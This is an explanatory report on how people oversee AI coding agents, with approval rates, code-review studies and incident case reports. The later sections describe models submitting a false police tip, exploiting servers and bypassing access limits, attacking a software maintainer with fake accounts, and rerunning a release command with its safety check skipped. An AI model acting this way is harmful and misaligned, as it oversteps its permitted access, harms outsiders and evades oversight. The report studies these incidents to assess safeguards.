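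People who watch an agent work also catch some mistakes only after they have happened, which is too late if they can't be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

In the same sample, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds, so people may supervise least closely where mistakes are hardest to find. But Anthropic could see only individual actions, and some companies may review the finished work later.

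Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification. On complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. The logs can't show how often it failed to ask when it should have, though such failures were common in experiments.

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate is for a 50% success rate in tests where failure did no harm, and few people would accept that rate from an unsupervised agent working on their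 database.

### Where people say no

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The company thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users approve these prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't establish that users are inattentive. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 5 dangerous commands and 25 harmless ones that the user doesn't want. An attentive user refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but most likely stops none of the dangerous commands. Anthropic would have to know what the commands would have done to tell these users apart. For that reason, its experiment with paid testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands, is better evidence of inattention.

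The figure for rejected plans shows that people often have something to say at that stage, though a rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one. A user may have changed her mind, and people who ask for a plan presumably want to discuss it. People know what they want the work to achieve, and a plan describes that in ordinary language, whereas they may have no idea what a long shell command does. One objection to a plan can also redirect dozens of later actions, and Gulati and colleagues found that correcting a mistaken goal works best early.

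People therefore probably do more good by reviewing plans than by checking a stream of routine commands. But reviewing plans can't replace checking commands, since an agent with a sound plan can still delete a database. Anthropic doesn't report whether work went better after users rejected a plan.

### Turning the prompts off

By June 2026, about 62% of users had avoided approval prompts by either using the mode that bypasses them or telling the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many others allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

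On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. People who had chosen a different default could keep it, and large organisations still had to opt in. In October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps. If auto mode's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

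Outside firms tried to defeat the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read while working. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Claude ran with no check, so that result is mostly due to the models rather than the check.

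Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages could mislead even if every grade were right, because they cover only flagged sessions. If people started a million sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones, these percentages would mean that 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones contained serious harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse despite its much lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions for either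 mode.

Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. A developer working on a live database had good reason to keep manual approval. Her agent's mistakes would do more damage than those of an agent building a hobby website, whichever mode either used.

Manual approval also doesn't mean that a person saw the harmful command. A user with a rule allowing any Python program gets no prompt when the agent runs one that deletes her customers' records. Auto mode ignores rules this broad and checks the command. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing an automated check with no check.

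Two smaller problems are that the sessions came only from accounts that let Anthropic use their data, and that an AI model did the grading. If the grader has the same blind spots as the classifier, it will overlook the harm the classifier let through. Like the experiment with testers, the result suggests that auto mode is safer, but it gives little idea of how much. Randomly assigning the default to some new users would have given a much better estimate.

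### Whether expertise helps

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take about ten minutes to read at the average speed Brysbaert found. Experts got 3,200 words per instruction, compared with about 600 for novices.

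Claude rated each person's expertise in the task, which didn't have to include programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a Python script must apply to the accounts and notices the case it gets wrong. Claude also judged whether the session had succeeded. A stricter measure of success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's confirmation.

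| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Success with hard evidence | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Success with hard evidence after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts only) |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and with users in the same broad type of occupation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to steer the agent fairly well. A background in programming mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software jobs had hard evidence of success, compared with 29% for everyone else.

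The ratings of expertise and success partly rest on the same evidence, though. Claude rated people as more expert partly for what they asked it to check, and someone who asks for tests is more likely to have passing tests in the record. Claude also considered who corrected whom, which may depend on how well the session was going. The gap in partial success is harder to explain this way, because that measure didn't require hard evidence. Even so, the study can't show that teaching a novice the subject would close the gap, only that sessions with signs of expertise go better.

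It also can't show whether experts miss fewer defects. Anthropic saw the session but not what happened to the work afterwards, so a change that passed its tests and broke a website a week later would count as a success.

### Few records from other companies

Similar data from other companies is scarce. Anthropic's February study cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. That fits the rise in automatic approval, but it could mean either that experienced developers ask for better code or that they check it less closely. Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners and found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by people. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an automated review mode, but there seem to be no public figures on how often its users refuse an action or a plan. It is therefore hard to know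 whether the 97% approval rate reflects how people treat agents in general or only how they respond to Claude Code's prompts.

### Inside the AI companies

Customers' logs also don't cover AI companies' own research, where Christiano fears a loss of control. If models improve twice as fast, they change twice as much during a two-month safety review. In November 2026, METR estimated that this was roughly the case at Anthropic.

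Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's main index of test results, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the same calculation for models from all developers gave only 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

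Outsiders can't check most of this. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

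METR's access to Anthropic's private report still made a difference. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found Anthropic's previous argument about this risk inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

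Both companies have since let outside assessors work on their premises. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to provide evaluators, although it would prefer pooled or government funding.

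OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of its models.

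Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than his promise.

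These assessors can report a danger but can't order a company to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who proposed them, compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking law, rejects the comparison, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Bank examiners can make a bank give up a line of business or, in extreme cases, close the bank. She thinks the assessors look much like an internal compliance department if an AI company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their findings. She also concedes that bank examiners have failed to prevent major bank collapses despite these powers, and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks.

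## Company records and surveys of code review

Software teams already keep the records needed to see what happens to the extra output from AI. Their tools log who wrote each change, when they proposed it, who commented on it and when somebody approved it, whichever AI system the author used.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined such logs with data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who never did. They took the non-adopter's records from a year earlier, because records from the same year might have included private AI use. Both developers had to be active on the matching date, because people tend to try new tools when they are busy.

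The researchers studied three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task unsupervised and return a pull request. The table gives the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times as many |
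| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 10% | 20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

Developers with all three kinds of tool changed 17 times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases. Autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves, so the 30% is the sum of the figures for the other two kinds.

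Much of the gain disappears before a colleague sees the code. Lines of code rise far more than commits, perhaps partly because agents write longer code for the same job. Another large part disappears between pull requests and releases, when colleagues normally review the code.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, is 0.25. At very high values, either input can replace the other. At zero, extra units of one are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones, and 0.25 is close to this case.

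Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while people put the same effort as before into the next. The next stage's output is then multiplied by

(θA^−3 + 1 − θ)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. The other quantity, θ, is the percentage by which the next stage's output grows when the earlier stage's output grows by 1%. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code gives 21% more output at the next stage. Ten times as much code gives 26% more, and so does an unlimited amount. With an elasticity of 1, ten times as much code would give more than three times the output. The model also implies that a modest improvement to a late stage such as review can raise final output more than a huge improvement in writing code.

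The study didn't measure review, though, so a review bottleneck is only one possible explanation for the drop from code to releases. A project that publishes a new version every month may keep to that schedule and put more into each version. People also have to decide what is worth building, which can take longer than checking it.

The release figure is also less reliable than the others. It covers only developers who had published something in the 11 weeks before adoption. It also differs greatly between tools, rising 29% for people who adopted Claude Code and hardly at all for users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. The researchers can't tell whether the tools or the people using them explain this difference. They saw only public projects, so the results may not apply to software that companies keep private. Demirer and colleagues disclose that two of the three researchers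 are paid consultants to Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools, though the modest effect on releases does little to promote that tool.

The researchers also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number has broadly risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps aren't very good, or people need longer to find them.

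### Review times at 655 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measures code review using records from Jellyfish, which sells companies software for tracking their engineering teams. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the paper's November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies from January 2021 to August 2026.

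The researchers estimated the effect of AI agents by comparing companies that adopted them at different times. If one company started in March and another in October, the second company's results between those months suggest what would have happened at the first without agents. This works only if the two would otherwise have developed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because a company's adoption date depends heavily on how long its legal and security checks take, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. The comparison would be misleading if companies typically bought agents as part of a wider push to ship more, since that push might have lengthened the review queue by itself.

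After adoption, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. Resolved issues, meaning finished work that the company has put into use, rose by only 13.7%, an estimate of borderline statistical significance. The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change and, according to the August version of the paper, sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

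The estimated effect on finished work has grown from one version of the paper to the next. An early version based on 500 companies, as described by Jellyfish, found no significant increase in features shipped. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12%, and by November their best estimate was slightly above 12%. The set of companies changed between versions, but the November data also cover five more months, during which the agents improved, so the gain in finished work may be increasing. Companies don't seem to have simply been finishing bigger tasks, because in August the researchers found no sign that the average task had become longer.

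### Three times as much code at Meta

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change merged by a person contained 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier. Each developer also submitted 51% more changes a month, and the researchers attribute over 80% of that growth to AI agents. Multiplying the two gives roughly three times as much code to review per developer.

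The share of changes that a reviewer looked at within 24 hours fell over the same period, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. The queue model would predict this for reviewers who were already busy, but the figures compare Meta with itself a year earlier, so other developments there could have contributed.

### What reviewers say about it

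Logs can show how quickly someone approved a change, but not whether she understood it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers directly. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of developers there and received 2,590 usable responses. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

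Most respondents said that keeping up with reviews was hard. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% said it had become harder, 22% said it had become easier, and the rest saw no change. The table shows how often they now met particular problems.

| Problem | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
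| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

AI seems to have improved the written descriptions of changes while making authors less able to answer questions about them. One reviewer said that when he asked a colleague why they hadn't done something differently, the colleague replied that the AI had done it and they had left it. Another reviewer coached an author's agent by having the author relay his comments, but in the end the agent couldn't do the job properly. Both reviewers were doing work that the author would once have done.

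Reviewers also used to adjust their effort to who wrote the code, reading quickly if a colleague's code usually worked. One interviewee said he could no longer do this because he didn't know how much of the code his colleague had thought about, so he had to review every change as carefully as an intern's. This suggests one way AI can slow reviews even when the code is no worse.

People's role in review is changing too. About 71% of respondents said they now paid more attention to higher-level matters, such as the design and purpose of a change, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees liked this, because AI reviewers had already dealt with the small errors. But 62% of respondents felt reviews offered fewer chances to mentor colleagues, and 56% found reviewing more draining than before.

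### AI reviewers and overloaded people

Newman and colleagues tried four measures of people's use of AI to review code, including whether they had ever done so and how often. None was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

AI reviewers probably didn't cause the extra difficulty. The most overloaded people may be the keenest to get help, and they could still be more overloaded than everyone else after it has worked. One interviewee, for example, said he wrote his review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews. The result is evidence that AI review hasn't solved the problem, but it can't show whether these people would have been worse off without it.

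About 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. People can easily be wrong about this, as the developers in METR's study were about their own speed. The survey also had a response rate of 9%. People with strong feelings about reviewing may have been more likely to answer, although the busiest may have had no time to.

The measures that developers rated most helpful mostly take effect before a reviewer opens the change. Developers wanted organisations to give review more time and resources, and to write down the unwritten rules of a codebase so that AI tools could follow them. They also wanted authors and automated tools to do more of the checking before review. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to revise their work with an AI reviewer before submitting it. This would shift effort back to the person who chose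 to generate the code and can most easily generate less of it. The survey can't show whether this requirement would reduce defects.

### Is slow review a failure?

Longer reviews could mean that people can't keep up or that they are reading more carefully. Woodruff, who writes about software design, argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without much thought. He changed his mind two days later, after reading Chen and Stratton's November paper. He now describes review as a safeguard that is working under a heavy load.

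The best evidence for his new view is the rise in comments. If reviewers had started approving changes with little scrutiny, they should have left fewer comments on each one. Lines of code grew only slightly faster than pull requests, so the average change was about 6% longer, which is too little to explain the rise. Revisions also increased, which suggests that reviewers were finding things they wanted the author to fix.

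The extra 58.5% of time in review is weaker evidence of careful reading. There were 35.7% more changes, so if reviewers had spent 58.5% longer working on each one, their total work would have more than doubled. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by only 43.4%, while coding labour fell by 22.7%. Much of the extra time was therefore probably spent waiting, for instance while an author made corrections. The longer wait before a review starts also involves no checking.

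Woodruff also attributes the gap between pull requests and finished work to reviewers catching bad code and sending it back. That is probably part of it, but authors may also be splitting one task into several pull requests or trying out ideas they later drop. To settle this, researchers would need to know what reviewers objected to and whether those objections were correct.

Other records fit the first reading better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company whose managers ordered staff to double their output with AI. People did some of the extra reviewing, but automated systems did most of it, and human review became thinner. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The queue for substantive reviews never returned to its earlier speed.

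Bodkin and colleagues found something similar in open-source projects for AI research. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024, while human comments per thousand lines fell, even on changes with no sign of AI use. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from the accounts that submitted the most. Many of the companies in Chen and Stratton's data apparently reassigned staff to reviewing, which volunteers who maintain open-source projects usually can't do. Woodruff suspects that companies that pay to monitor their engineering are also more disciplined than most.

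Even those companies can't quickly solve the problem by hiring. In their records, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if reviewers were picked at random. New employees need time to gain that familiarity, and people gain it partly by writing code, which they now do less.

Chen and Stratton's model gives companies a strong reason to speed up reviews anyway. In their simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but a manager who sees them will probably ask why reviews are so slow. Reviews can get faster because changes are smaller and tests are better, or because reviewers approve changes without reading them. Woodruff points out that the two look the same on a dashboard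 that shows only the time to approval.

### Defects that get through

A company has to count the errors that reach users to tell them apart. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after companies adopted agents. This is mildly encouraging, since those companies were probably finishing somewhat more work. But a bug report exists only if someone notices a problem and writes it down, and the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers interviewed for the paper mentioned outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve any such code.

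*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that Faros AI, another company that sells tools for monitoring engineering teams, found that teams with high AI adoption completed 21% more tasks, spent 91% longer on reviews and had 9% more bugs. If the figures cover the same work, these teams had about 10% fewer bugs per task, but their users still encountered more bugs in total. The teams chose how much AI to use, so the comparison can't show that AI caused either result.

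Companies also count reverts, in which someone undoes a change after it has been merged. At the company that ordered its staff to double their output, the share of changes reverted stayed stable. This is somewhat reassuring, because careless reviewing should lead to more reverts. But if a team goes from 10 reverts in 1,000 changes to 15 in 2,000, its revert rate falls from 1% to 0.75% while the number of bad changes it undoes rises by half. Revert counts also exclude defects that nobody has noticed and those that programmers fix with a new change instead of a revert.

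Some defects are hard to notice because they affect something other than what the change was meant to fix. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix for an email product that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way everyone views their mail nearly all the time. The team realised this only after merging it. Some other interviewees had the impression that small regressions of this kind had become more common.

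Meta's RADAR system automatically reviews low-risk code changes. It scores each change for risk, has a language model read the code, and runs tests. It can then merge many of the passing changes without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents (failures in live systems) a fiftieth as often.

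This doesn't mean that RADAR is a better reviewer than a person, because it handles changes that Meta already expects to be safe, such as deleting unused code. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags the riskiest 10% of changes, including 60% of those that lead to incidents. Each of the other changes would then be about a thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as one of the flagged changes, whoever reviewed it. RADAR is usually stricter, accepting only the safest half of changes from AI tools with a good record, the safest fifth from other automated sources, and by default the safest twentieth from people. It also excludes any of Meta's standard AI coding tasks that has caused an incident in the past 60 days.

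The low incident rate suggests that Meta can identify many changes that need little human attention, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest. To learn whether people would have caught anything that RADAR missed, Meta could also send a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare how often each group causes an incident. The sample would have to be large because incidents are so rare, but RADAR handles more than 25,000 changes a day, so Meta could collect one quickly.

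## Case reports of AI actions noticed late

Company records can show how many incidents occurred, but rarely how one happened. A report on a single incident can describe what someone asked the AI system to do, what it did instead, who could have noticed, and whether anyone could undo the result.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, indicated that it might have information about one of the cases, and submitted it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

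The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached them. If it had, a detective would have had no reason to suspect it came from an AI system doing an exercise. She might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person, and a later apology from Anthropic wouldn't have undone that.

Nobody prevented this partly because the pages were random and the model invented the tasks, so no person had decided that this form was suitable for practice. Anthropic must have had a record of the session, because it later described what had happened. Anyone who read that record could have found the evidence, but the company had a great many such records.

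Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

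Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Outsiders can't easily check this because the company withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic is changing how it trains Claude and has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting off access is the more dependable remedy, because a model with no connection can't submit a form to the police, however badly it misjudges the task. An approval prompt would depend on someone reading it, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The drawback of cutting off access is that tests on imitation websites may reveal less about how a model behaves on real ones.

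### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions wrongly said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

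Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a session) and disclosed the incidents on 30 July. It used an AI agent to speed up the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR. One contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

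The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A person spending one minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them all. Anthropic instead scanned them automatically for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. At the same pace, one person would need about 77 years to read those.

The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. This is some reassurance, but Anthropic already knew about those four, so finding them again was an easy test of the method. A Claude model was also judging Claude models, and it might overlook the same things they did. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts do not give a useful rate of misbehaviour, because the vast majority of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could have reached a real system.

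### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. In a hacking exercise, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. The safeguards that normally limit hacking by Anthropic's released models were off.

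In 9 of the 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer might have noticed something odd, but would not have expected a stranger's contribution to be part of a government test.

The institute published its first report on 4 August, at most about five weeks after the test. It no longer turns on internet access by default. In a further report in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, it said no harm had resulted. A project's maintainers can reject bad code and block fake accounts, but they can't recover the time this takes.

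The rate of nine runs out of 43, about 21%, applies only to a hacking exercise with the safeguards off. We can infer very little from it about how often such things happen in ordinary use, such as when someone uses Claude to plan a holiday.

When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise didn't make it attack less often. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, which makes it less likely that it had simply failed to understand what it was doing. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the drop in attacks may overstate their improvement.

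### Everyday misunderstandings

Most agent errors are far more ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, and programmers often keep some on their own computer and others on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on her own computer.

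She could have noticed the deletion as soon as she looked at the commands. Otherwise, a colleague might have discovered it on returning to a half-finished feature, perhaps weeks later. Anthropic describes the deletion as irreversible. A team can sometimes restore a branch from a copy on somebody's computer, but they are less likely to find one as people tidy up their files. The agent could have avoided the problem by asking which branches she meant, but agents in experiments often failed to ask such questions.

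The other examples also involve an agent guessing at what the user would allow:

- A user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster of computers, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. It could have been someone else's.
- An agent got an error when it tried to log in to a service, so it searched the user's files for other credentials instead of asking for permission.
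- A command to release software failed a safety check. The agent ran the command again with an option that skipped the check.

Anthropic built auto mode's classifier partly to block actions like these. In a test on 52 real examples, the classifier allowed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, "clean up the PR" doesn't necessarily give the agent permission to overwrite the pull request's history. The same kind of vague instruction had misled the agents. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by Anthropic's staff.

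The 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The log therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and it can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong.

### An error that passed every review

Sometimes several people and AI systems check the work and an error still gets through. Moonwell is a service that lets people borrow cryptocurrency if they deposit other cryptocurrency as collateral. If the collateral becomes worth too little to cover a loan, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral in return. Automated programs, or bots, compete to do this fastest. The service therefore depends on accurate prices.

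In February 2026, a contributor submitted a pull request that changed how Moonwell obtained some of its prices, including that of cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 ether (a cryptocurrency). The software should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether, but it skipped that step and priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12.

Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH as collateral and borrowed $1,000. In simplified terms, a bot could now repay $1.12 of her loan and take her token, which was worth $2,200. She would still owe about $999 but have little reason to repay it, since she had no collateral to get back, so Moonwell would lose that money. Bots took 1,096 cbETH in this way. Some users also exploited the low price to borrow cbETH against very little collateral. Moonwell ended up with about $1.78 million in unpaid loans.

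Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous article on a site that covers cryptocurrency losses, describes the checks on the code change. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, read all four changed files and left four comments. People then reviewed and merged the change, and 99.1% of the votes in Moonwell's governance process were in favour of putting it into effect.

The new price went live at 18:01 UTC on 15 February. Moonwell's risk manager noticed the error within four minutes and restricted new borrowing, but bots had begun taking collateral almost immediately. They could continue because correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Nobody could bypass this delay, according to Moonwell's own report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. Such delays give users time to object to harmful changes, but this one held up the correction. Four minutes is by far the shortest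 detection time in these cases, and the losses were still large.

It isn't clear that an AI system made the mistake. The pull request credited Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, which shows that the contributor used it but not which lines it wrote. Rekt blames Claude for the error, but lists only tidying and some safeguards as Claude's contributions, not the price calculation. One of those safeguards checked that prices were above zero, so a price of $1.12 would pass. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first attributed the flaw to Claude later softened his criticism and said even senior developers could have made the same mistake.

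The auditor also criticised Moonwell's testing. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy, quoted by Protos, pointed out that none of the project's tests checked whether a price was sensible. Comparing the new price with the market price would have exposed the error at once. Moonwell had good reason to check, since other pricing failures had left it with $1.7 million in unpaid loans in October 2025 and $3.7 million in November.

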